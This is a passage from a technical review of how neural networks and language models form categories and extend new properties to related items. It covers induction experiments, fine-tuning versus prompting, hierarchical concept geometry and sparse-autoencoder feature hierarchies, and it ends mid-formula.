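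Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in image networks. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to recover than shape from the trained network's representations. When shape and texture were paired in the same way, shape was easier to recover. The three features had the same ranking in untrained networks with random weights, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict which features it will use, which takes little computation. This is a modest example of forecasting from representations measured before training, although it concerns visible features rather than learned categories.

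### Easy features take up more room

A network that needs only one of two features may not learn the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report both features through separate outputs, so that they needed both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

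The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later discussed these experiments in *Representation biases*, giving the figures as over 50 percent for the easy feature and only about 5 percent for the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, while it was learning the hard one.

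Easy features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other reason is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in the representation. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the feature's four inputs. Features present in 10 percent of examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in half.

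The bias appeared in several types of network, including transformers, with some exceptions. ResNets, image networks in which a layer's input can skip past it, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, even though they learned colour first. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. These experiments used artificial data, but Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues in which ResNets trained on ordinary photographs again tended to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, though complex features still played a part in their decisions.

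Under the inner-product rule, this bias could affect how a new property generalizes. Suppose a representation contains only an easy and a hard feature, each either present or absent, and the easy one accounts for ten times as much variation. Their values can then be written as ±√10 and ±1. If the network learns that an example with both features has property X, its output is (10 − 1) / 11 = 0.82 for an example with only the easy feature and −0.82 for an example with only the hard feature. The network generalizes X almost entirely by the easy feature, even though the example it learned from is equally consistent with either one.

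Lampinen and colleagues found a bias in this direction when they trained new classifiers on a finished network's representations, with the easy and hard features equally predictive of the new label. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong.

A feature can affect a network's answers even when it takes up little of the representation. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about the hard feature by adding or subtracting that feature's pattern, without changing its answers about the easy one. Methods that rely on the largest differences between representations can miss such a feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

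Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on the same hard tasks can look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks. This is a serious problem for working out everything a network computes. It matters less for predicting which cases a network will generalize a new property to, because new output weights favour the same large features that dominate the similarity measure. These predictions are most likely to fail when the new examples fit the hard feature and contradict the easy one, since a network that has learned both can use either.

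## How language models extend a new fact to related things

A language model can in principle form categories as the linear network did, even without a table of animals and their properties, because its training text describes robins and sparrows in many of the same ways. Misra and colleagues found early evidence that models do this when they ran the "can dax" experiment on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models that learn by filling in missing words. After learning that one to five members of a category had a made-up property, each model extended it more strongly to the category's other members than to outsiders, even outsiders with very similar vectors. The hardest test used six animals that share more properties with another category than with their own, as dolphins do with fish. The models still tended to favour an animal's own category.

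*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 110 people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 often seemed to react to the order of the arguments. GPT-4, like people, favoured arguments with similar premises and conclusions, typical premises or narrow conclusions. But like Sloman's feature model, it didn't show non-monotonicity when the conclusion was about a single kind. People tended to find these arguments weaker with an extra premise from outside the category, while GPT-4 preferred them, often with the explanation that more examples make a conclusion stronger. The human participants didn't show the diversity effect that earlier studies had found.

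### Taxonomy and similarity in the same answers

Rodriguez and colleagues studied property inheritance by asking four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The questions covered 44 broad categories, such as birds, toys and vehicles, and 1,281 narrower ones. For every member of a category the researchers added a non-member, choosing half of the non-members to be as similar to the category as possible and half to be as different as possible. They scored each answer by

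relative probability of Yes = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

For example, if a model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. *Taxonomic sensitivity* is the share of questions on which the score is above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models also usually answered No when the property changed partway through the question, so their answers didn't depend only on whether the two nouns went together.

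The scores also rose with similarity. They had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with similarity measured using the human-derived vectors from the bee and penguin example, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for a measure based on how people use words in text. These correlations are hard to interpret alone because most members of a category also resemble it, so Rodriguez and colleagues separated similar from dissimilar items among both members and non-members. Members mostly averaged above 0.5 even when they were dissimilar. Non-members scored higher when they were similar, but their average seldom passed 0.5, except in Llama 3 8B. Whether the models extended the property depended mostly on membership, and similarity affected how confidently they did so.

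To find where a model computes this judgement, the researchers swapped parts of its representations between questions. Suppose a model outputs Yes for the question of whether robins inherit a property from birds, and No for the same question about orchids. The researchers copy part of the representation from the robin question into the orchid question, then run the rest of the model's computation. If that part carries the information that one thing is a kind of the other, the answer about orchids should change to Yes. The information may be spread over many numbers, so the researchers use a training procedure called *distributed alignment search* to look for the directions in the representation that, when swapped, best produce the expected answers.

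The swaps worked well around the last part of the second noun, at layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. A search this flexible might find something in any network, so Rodriguez and colleagues repeated it with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of Yes and No, and the swaps were always less successful.

They then tested the directions they found on questions where membership and similarity conflict, such as those about penguins and bees. The table shows the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, with similarity measured by the human-derived vectors.

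| Model | Mixed questions | Questions where the two conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 |

If these directions encoded only category membership, similarity wouldn't affect the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' representations entangle taxonomy with similarity. The size of the effect depends on the kind of similarity, and the scores fell by only 3 to 5 points with the measure based on word use. The search may also have missed a purer representation of membership.

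In a taxonomy, robins inherit properties from birds but not the reverse, and the models followed this rule only partly. When the researchers reversed the nouns and asked whether birds inherit a property from robins, the models changed their answer from Yes to No only 24 to 49 percent of the time. Answering Yes isn't necessarily wrong, because a property of robins is some evidence about birds. The wording of the question also matters, since a different prompt raised the smallest model's figure from 24 to 55 percent.

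### An invented taxonomy

Researchers can't be sure what a model has already read about a real animal such as a penguin, so Sobotka and colleagues invented eight things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". They arranged them in a tree with two groups of four, each divided into two pairs. All eight things share two properties, each group of four shares two more, and each pair shares another two. Two things therefore have six properties in common if they belong to the same pair, four if they belong to the same group but different pairs, and two if they belong to different groups. Sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" state these properties one at a time, and no sentence mentions a category.

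The researchers resumed pre-training two openly available model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and mixed in the invented sentences for 5,000 steps. Four of the 32 passages in each batch came from the taxonomy, and the rest from the model's usual text. The models predicted the next word, as in ordinary pre-training, whereas Misra and colleagues had trained theirs to judge sentences true or false.

One further property, "chubbles bragely", tested induction. The models read that bisder has it but never read whether ruper, the other member of the pair, has it too. Each of the six remaining things had its own control property, such as "chubbles rourly". The *induction advantage* measures how much more readily a model gives ruper the test property than the controls:

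induction advantage = average over sentence templates of [log p(test property | ruper) − average log p(control property | ruper)]

If a model gives "bragely" a probability of 0.08 after "ruper chubbles" and each control ending 0.02, the advantage for that template is ln(0.08 / 0.02) = 1.39. An advantage of zero would mean the test property had spread to ruper no more than the controls had. Sobotka and colleagues averaged this advantage over 12 templates, ten of which had not appeared in training, so a model couldn't succeed by completing a familiar sentence.

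In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, which have 160 million and 1 billion parameters, the test property became most probable for bisder, which the models had been trained on. It was less probable for ruper, but still well above the controls. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, ruper's advantage over the controls disappeared. This shows that the models extended the new property to ruper only when bisder and ruper had other properties in common.

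The induction advantage combines controls from the neighbouring pair with controls from the other group of four, so it doesn't show whether generalization weakens gradually with distance in the tree. The cosine similarity of the representations did decrease gradually, from items in the same pair to items in the same group of four to items in different groups, as the linear theory predicts.

The researchers also tried to recover the tree from the representations with a clustering method that matches things into pairs, then matches the pairs, and so on. It recovered the tree exactly from OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly from Pythia 160M, but failed on both models before they were given the invented sentences. The method always produces a balanced tree, but it has to find the groupings, and only one of the 315 possible balanced trees of eight things is correct.

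The models did not retain the new categories after training on the invented sentences stopped. Within a few hundred steps, they lost both the facts and the induction advantage.

### More pre-training helped, but more parameters did not

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from different points in the models' original pre-training. With a few exceptions, the more ordinary text a model had already been trained on, the larger its induction advantage. That text had nothing to do with bisders, so general training on language seems to help a model form new categories.

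Increasing model size had the opposite effect. When Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters were given the same invented sentences, the induction advantage tended to fall as size increased. It was also lower in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. The researchers suggest that larger models can memorize each fact separately before there is much need to group things. For a smaller model, learning what a pair has in common may be easier than storing every fact about both members.

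If so, larger models should memorize faster and develop the induction advantage more slowly, and the larger Pythia models did both. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because something else that varies with size could cause both effects. For example, the learning rates also differed, because each model kept the one from its original run. A better test would also vary the amount of invented text, since larger models may need more of it before they form categories. Sobotka and colleagues leave this for future work.

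The result is also about forming new categories, so larger models may still be better at using familiar ones. In the experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had higher taxonomic sensitivity than Gemma 2 2B. The trend that Sobotka and colleagues found may not continue in the leading commercial models, since the largest model they tested had only 7 billion parameters.

A tree of eight things with no exceptions is also much tidier than real categories. The researchers expect a larger or noisier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it. That seems reasonable for random noise, but less so for categories that cross-cut one another, since a single cross-cutting property changed where a new property spread in the linear network.

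The invented facts also appeared in training far more often than rare facts appear in ordinary text. With fewer repetitions, the models failed to memorize even the facts stated in training, so they had nothing to generalize. The researchers repeated the experiment with a much larger batch, in which the invented sentences made up only about 0.1% of the text. Pythia 160M still favoured ruper over the controls but learned to do so more slowly.

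### When the prompt contradicts the training

Categories sometimes change, as when a company reorganises its departments. To imitate this, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one taxonomy and then on another that regrouped the same eight things. The old grouping had less and less effect on the models' answers, but they still learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first.

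A prompt can change the grouping without further training. In another experiment, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B learned only the shared properties in training and first read about the test property in the prompt. They extended it to other members of the category they had learned in training. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer from text to pictures. Models that had learned to identify only specific things in images, such as parrots, could recognise that an image contained a bird, using what they had learned about birds from text.

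Sobotka and colleagues then gave the models prompts that grouped the things differently from their training. As the prompts included more examples, the models came to extend the test property according to the new grouping. The researchers say that a few examples overrode what the models had learned from far more evidence. But each example lists every property in the new taxonomy, so a few of them amount to a complete description repeated several times.

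Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged ordinary words on a hidden grid or ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists in which neighbouring words appeared together. Given enough text, the model's representations of the words came to match the hidden arrangement. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a later layer, matching their positions on the ring.

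The model's representation of the days of the week was harder to change. The model already represented the days as a circle in their usual order. After it had read many examples of a scrambled order, the two directions with the most variation still contained this circle, and the next two contained the new one. Even so, with enough examples, the model followed the new order accurately. Someone who looked only at the two directions with the most variation would have expected it to follow the old order.

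A model can also represent a new arrangement without being able to make much use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave similar lists to Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models could usually continue a list with a valid neighbour. Their accuracy dropped when the list was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply, although their representations matched the grid just as well.

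The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. Accuracy was only about 40 percent even on a grid of 16 words, one of the easier cases. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failure. Leading models that write out their reasoning had some success but made many mistakes. The override that Sobotka and colleagues found may therefore be weaker in other tasks, since their models only had to complete another sentence like the ones they had just read.

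### Learning a fact and reading it

Experiments suggest that how far a model extends a new fact depends partly on whether it learned the fact in training or read it in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". They wrote 2,200 short articles about this world, then either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the articles or put a sample of them in its prompt.

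Reading the articles improved the model's answers more overall than fine-tuning on them did, especially when a question required reversing a statement or combining two. The articles contained every fact needed for these answers. For example, a model told that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony, because members of a category inherit its properties.

The gap was widest on a separate set of facts about fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that named a film director and then described her, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. With the same sentences in the prompt, it was nearly always right. In the nonsense world, fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer the answer. For example, reading that eagles have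 wings may help a model conclude that eagles are birds.

The hardest test resembled the one with the muffelet, the invented breed of dog. The articles stated only which broader category a new thing belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. People find this easy, but the model did poorly after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using facts in its prompt. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) found that examples and instructions can get models to extend properties to new concepts. But after a small change to the task, some models relied on superficial cues in the prompt.

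A smaller version of Gemini did better on some tests after fine-tuning than with the articles in its prompt, including the test that required combining two statements. Fine-tuning also improved when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model read the articles and write out what followed from them, then added those conclusions to the training text. This often produced better results than putting the articles in the prompt. How far a fact spreads therefore depends partly on whether the training text also states its consequences.

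### Spread beyond the categories

Fine-tuning can also spread a property too far. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The facts came in pairs, some sensible, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and others arbitrary, such as living in a particular country and using a particular programming language. The training data included the first fact for everyone but the second for only about a fifth of the people. The researchers then asked each model for the missing second facts and ranked ten answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. Random guessing would give an average rank of 4.5.

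For cities and the languages people actually speak there, the average rank of the expected answer was between 0 and 0.13. For arbitrary pairs, it was below 2 in 17 of the 20 results. The models had learned to predict the same programming language for people who live in the same country, in some cases after as few as four examples per group. The worst result, 4.55, came when Qwen 2 7B had to learn to associate real cities with the wrong languages, so existing knowledge can make a new association harder to learn.

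Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer transformer, which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. They show that training such a pair of matrices favours solutions with a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the strengths of the modes in the combined matrix. A table of two people illustrates why this fills in missing facts:

| Person | Lives in France | Codes in Java |
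|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For values of x up to 1, the strengths of the table's two modes add up to √((x − 1)² + 4). This sum is smallest when x is 1, so minimising it makes Raul a Java programmer. If training instead kept the sum of the squared entries small, it would minimise 3 + x² and leave x at 0. Huang and colleagues found that their small transformer made the inference with two separate matrices but failed when a single matrix replaced them. The argument doesn't depend on whether living in France has anything to do with Java, so the same process can produce both good and false inferences.

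A new fact can even spread to things that bear little resemblance to the original example. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that said people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. The questions about these things all ask for a colour. Questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs, were affected much less.

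The researchers measured this leakage as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated questions on the same theme. If the model's probability of calling sand vermilion rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. Of eight measurements they could make before training, the best predictor of leakage was the probability the model already gave the keyword in the new text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to leak, and more predictable ones leaked very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

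Sun and colleagues could therefore use a model's behaviour before training to predict how much a fact would leak. Their measure reflects how surprising the fact is, but doesn't show which questions it will affect. They chose the themes themselves, so predicting where a fact will spread would also require knowing which questions the model treats as similar.

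## How category structure is found and measured inside a model

The easiest way to find out which questions a model treats as alike is to watch how it generalizes, but using those groupings to explain the generalization can be circular, as it can in studies of people. If a model extends "can dax" from robins to bats and bees but not to penguins, saying that it did so because it has a category of flying animals only restates the result.

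The same observation is more useful for predicting where the model will extend another property. But making the observation requires fine-tuning the model first, and the other property may follow a different classification, just as people use different classifications when they generalize about genes and diseases.

A measurement of a model's categories can explain how it generalizes only if researchers make it before the model learns the new property. They must also choose the layer, the measure of similarity and any cutoffs without looking at the result. The method should find weaker structure in made-up categories and in a network with random weights; otherwise, its results aren't evidence of what the model has learned. Changing the structure should also change the model's answers, because a representation can contain a pattern that later layers don't use. Rodriguez and colleagues tested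 for this effect by swapping parts of representations between questions.

### Right angles between a category and its members

In its last step, a language model takes the inner product of its representation of the text so far with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word is more probable when its inner product is larger. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what arrangement of vectors would let a model make animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds.

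Suppose the vector for animal is (2, 0), for mammal (2, 1) and for bird (2, −1). The mammal and bird vectors add (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the animal vector, both at right angles to it. If "dog" has the mammal vector and "sparrow" has the bird vector, adding (2, 0) to the representation of the text raises both words' scores by 4. The odds of "dog" against "sparrow" stay the same, while the odds of either against "brick", whose vector is (0, 0), rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the mammal vector were (3, 1), the same addition would raise the score of "dog" by 6 and that of "sparrow" by only 4, which would favour mammals over birds.

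Park and colleagues proved that if a model has vectors that change one concept in isolation like this, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's must be at right angles to the parent's. Sibling categories should have similar vectors, because both contain their parent's vector. In the example, the cosine between the mammal and bird vectors is 0.6.

They tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They whitened the word vectors, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words. The other 30 percent scored close to the value the theory predicts for members, and random words scored near zero. Adding the vector that leads from plant to animal changed the log odds between plant and animal words by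 an average of 5.13, and those between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. Each parent category's vector was nearly perpendicular to the difference between a child category's vector and its own.

But right angles are weak evidence because they are common in high-dimensional spaces. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) ran Park and colleagues' code on categories of random objects and found the same geometry. It also found right angles between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, and in untrained random vectors.

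The difference between a word's vector and its category's vector can be orthogonal to the category's vector even when the category is made up. Suppose three words with nothing in common have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we call them all "bleggs". If we use their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as the vector for blegg, the first word's vector minus the blegg vector is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its inner product with the blegg vector is 0.

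Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they shuffled the word vectors, the right angles remained as long as the parent's word list included all of the child's words. When they drew separate 70 percent samples for parent and child, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled vectors but not from the real ones. Sibling categories also had similar vectors only in the real data. Gemma's word vectors therefore do reflect WordNet's categories. The best evidence for this is that the vectors of words in a category resemble one another, including those of words left out of the estimate, and the right angles add little to that evidence.

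### The same geometry from word counts

Word vectors could acquire this arrangement even if the model had no use for changing concepts separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For each pair of words, they use a measure that is approximately

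log [P(both words) / (P(one word) × P(the other word))]

where P(both words) is the probability that the two appear within a short stretch of text. On average, this measure falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words in the hierarchy. The vectors produced by word2vec, a simple method that gives each word a single vector, depend only on such counts. Nava and Wyart could therefore derive their geometry from the curve.

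Their fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links. For a tree that divides organisms into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, the curve gives a value for every pair of the seven words. The table of these values splits into modes much like those in Saxe and colleagues' table of items and properties. The mode shared by all the words has a strength of 3.47, the one that separates plants from animals has 2.71, and the ones that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have 1.80 each. Nava and Wyart proved that if the measure is positive and falls with distance, broader splits in regular trees like this one are always at least as strong as narrower ones.

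They then sampled many trees of 15 words from WordNet. The main directions in both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. Vectors calculated from the curve alone also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues found.

Nava and Wyart's word-count theory predicts that the same geometry will appear in simple word vectors as well as in language models, and that broad distinctions will account for more of the variation than fine ones. Park and colleagues' theory makes neither prediction. It predicts exact right angles, whereas the word-count theory predicts approximate ones, even with perfect data. The measured angles are close to 90 degrees but not exact, which fits the word-count theory slightly better, although Park and colleagues never expected training to produce perfect vectors.

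A sharper test would use words that often appear together in text but belong to different categories, such as "bee" and "flower". Their co-occurrence would make their vectors more similar, but a vector that changed only whether a word is an animal would have to separate them.

If Nava and Wyart are right, a hierarchy in the word vectors is not evidence of a special mechanism for reasoning about hierarchies. The hierarchy could still affect how a new property spreads, because the result under the inner-product rule depends on the vectors, not on how they arose. A more serious limitation is that both studies examine only the vectors for single words at the model's output. Fine-tuning also changes the inner layers, where a word's representation depends on its context.

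### How an autoencoder finds features, and what it misses

To study inner layers without choosing the categories in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe one that calculates the strength of each feature i from a representation x, then rebuilds x from those strengths:

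fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

The vector eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b and bᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × |dᵢ|

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original, and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them at a time.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word or word fragment, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and others responded to code errors or deception. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features were never active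 in a sample of 10 million word fragments. Later researchers have used the same method to look for features of a model's persona.

The autoencoder's features can leave out parts of a model's categories. This can happen even though researchers don't specify which features to find, which makes the features seem like an independent measurement. In *feature splitting*, the autoencoder learns several narrow features, such as one for commas and one for question marks, but no general feature for punctuation. In *feature absorption*, a general feature exists but doesn't fire on some members of its category because a narrower feature fires instead.

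The penalty on active features explains why absorption happens. Suppose the first number in a representation stands for being a female name and the second for being "Lily", so that Mary is (1, 0) and Lily is (1, 1). An autoencoder could represent Lily with two features, each with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. But a single Lily feature pointing along (1, 1) can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If the autoencoder learns that feature, the general one will fire on every female name except Lily.

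This can lead to a wrong prediction. Mary activates only the general feature and Lily only her own, so someone comparing their active features would find none in common and expect a new property of Mary not to spread to Lily. But by the inner-product rule, with Mary's squared length of 1, the property spreads to Lily at full strength. The autoencoder's description misses an overlap between the two names that is present in the model's representation.

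*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for autoencoder features that detect a word's first letter. Some of these features failed to fire on words that did begin with the letter, and another feature carried the information instead. Changing the autoencoder's settings reduced the problem but did not remove it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95 percent of words beginning with S but misses an unpredictable 5 percent.

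### Trees and graphs of features

Several groups have tried to reduce these gaps by training autoencoders to learn how their features relate to each other. A common rule treats one feature as the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule accepts many false pairs. One feature in the paper's autoencoder had no clear meaning but fired on a fifth of all word fragments, so it counted as the parent of unrelated features. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The rule therefore counted it as the parent of a feature that fired on those two words.

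Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition about direction. They train a simple classifier to detect when the child is active, and take its weights, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is then

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

which is high only if both features point towards the concept. The politics feature and its supposed parent scored low. In the autoencoder they designed, a child can fire only if its parent does, and the features at each level must rebuild the original together with those above them. On GPT-2 small, it found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did. It also left many features permanently inactive, and some of its pairs still failed the direction test.

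A tree gives each feature at most one parent, so it can't represent a bagel as both a bread and a breakfast food. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces AG-SAE, an autoencoder that allows any number of parents. It compares whole sets of possible parents, keeps the set that best accounts for the child feature, and checks that the child adds something beyond those parents. It then uses the resulting graph to retrain the features and repeats the process.

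They first tested AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. It recovered all 24 sets of parents and rejected all 32 false relations they had planted as decoys. An ordinary autoencoder also found all 24 features, which shows that finding the right features is not enough to determine how they are related. Cao and colleagues' tree found only ten.

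On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 65 percent of AG-SAE's 30,720 features had neither parents nor children. Among those with parents, 24 percent had more than one. For example, a feature for appellants in court cases had three parents: features for phrases about appeals, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties to a lawsuit. All three were active in 442 of the 484 places where the appellant feature was active.

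The correct relations in a real model are not known, so Shen and colleagues checked samples of the relations in three ways. They tested whether each relation held on new text and whether the child added information beyond its parents. They also had a language model judge whether each relation made sense, without being told which method had produced it.

| Method | Parents allowed | Relations that passed all three checks |
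|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | Any number | 70% |
| HSAE, an earlier tree-based design | One | 51% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, graph added afterwards | Any number | 41% |
| Tree SAE | One | 19% |

AG-SAE's lead comes partly from the first two checks, which resemble the criteria it uses to choose parents. On the judgement of meaning, 77 percent of its single-parent relations passed, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary autoencoder. For relations with several parents, the figures were 75 and 58 percent. AG-SAE also had much less absorption, scoring 9 against the ordinary autoencoder's 51.

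### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model or the tool

The methods in the table all analysed the same layer of the same model but produced different hierarchies, so at least part of each hierarchy comes from the method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that in hierarchies learned from image representations, parent features were typically more specific than their children, the reverse of what a taxonomy requires. It also found that some groupings came only from things that happened to appear together.

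The number of features in an autoencoder also affects which categories it finds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a small autoencoder should learn one general feature for a whole family, such as fruit. A medium-sized one should lose the general feature and learn one for each combination of parent and child, such as fruit-and-apple. A large enough one should learn fruit, apple and pear separately, so the general feature would return. If so, a general feature may be missing only because the autoencoder is the wrong size. This prediction seems to conflict with earlier findings that splitting and absorption persist or get worse as autoencoders grow, so it needs testing at larger sizes.

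*HiPACE* (2026) gives the best evidence that some of the structure belongs to the model. It tested families of concepts from WordNet and fixed its measure before applying it to families not used to develop it. In Pythia 160M, the directions of parent and child features followed the predicted pattern on the new families, with groups of randomly chosen siblings as a control. But in interventions on the model, the parent and child directions had similar effects. The model's behaviour depended on the region of its representation that the whole family occupied, and no single feature acted as the parent.

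This suggests measuring the whole region a family occupies when forecasting, and treating labels like "parent" with caution. If two autoencoders of different sizes lead to different forecasts for the same model, at least one forecast is wrong.

### Comparing models' categories with people's

A model's categories can be real without being the ones people use. Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They scored each way of grouping the items by

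cost = I(items; categories) + β × (spread within categories)

where I is the information that a category gives about which item it contains, and β sets how much the spread matters. For eight equally likely items, two categories of four give 1 bit of information, while four pairs give 2 bits. The finer grouping is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the spread enough.

Groups formed from the models' representations broadly matched people's categories, but the models poorly captured how typical of its category people judged each item to be. The models' groups also scored better on the measure of compression. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep distinctions that make their categories less compact but more useful in varied situations. The comparison favours the models if the spread of items within each group is calculated from the models' own vectors,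 because their groups were formed from those vectors. The weak match with typicality matters more for induction, since people extend new properties more readily from typical members of a category.

Vision models differ from people most clearly in how they represent broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, had people and models choose the odd one out of three images. Each set tested broad distinctions between kinds of thing, fine distinctions within a kind, or the boundaries between classes. Standard models represented similarities between closely related things better than they represented broad groups such as animals and artefacts.

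The researchers then trained one model to imitate human judgements and used its answers to adjust other models. The adjusted models agreed with people more closely, learned new classes better from a few examples, and did better on images unlike their training images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models' category structure and the models then generalized better. But the adjustment may also have changed other things, and the result shows only that more human-like categories helped on tasks that people had designed.

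### Geometry as a warning sign

Forecasting would be easier if researchers could trace everything a model computes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team is shifting its focus to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for simple measurements that predict failure without explaining it, much as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the connection.

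They trained image networks on ten classes of object. Each class forms a cloud of points in the last hidden layer, and the researchers described the clouds with three numbers: the *effective dimension* D, or how many directions a cloud spreads in; the *effective radius* R, or how widely it spreads; and the *utility* ψ, which is low when the network compresses the clouds more than it needs to. These determine how many dimensions are needed, on average, to separate P classes:

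N = P × D / (ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

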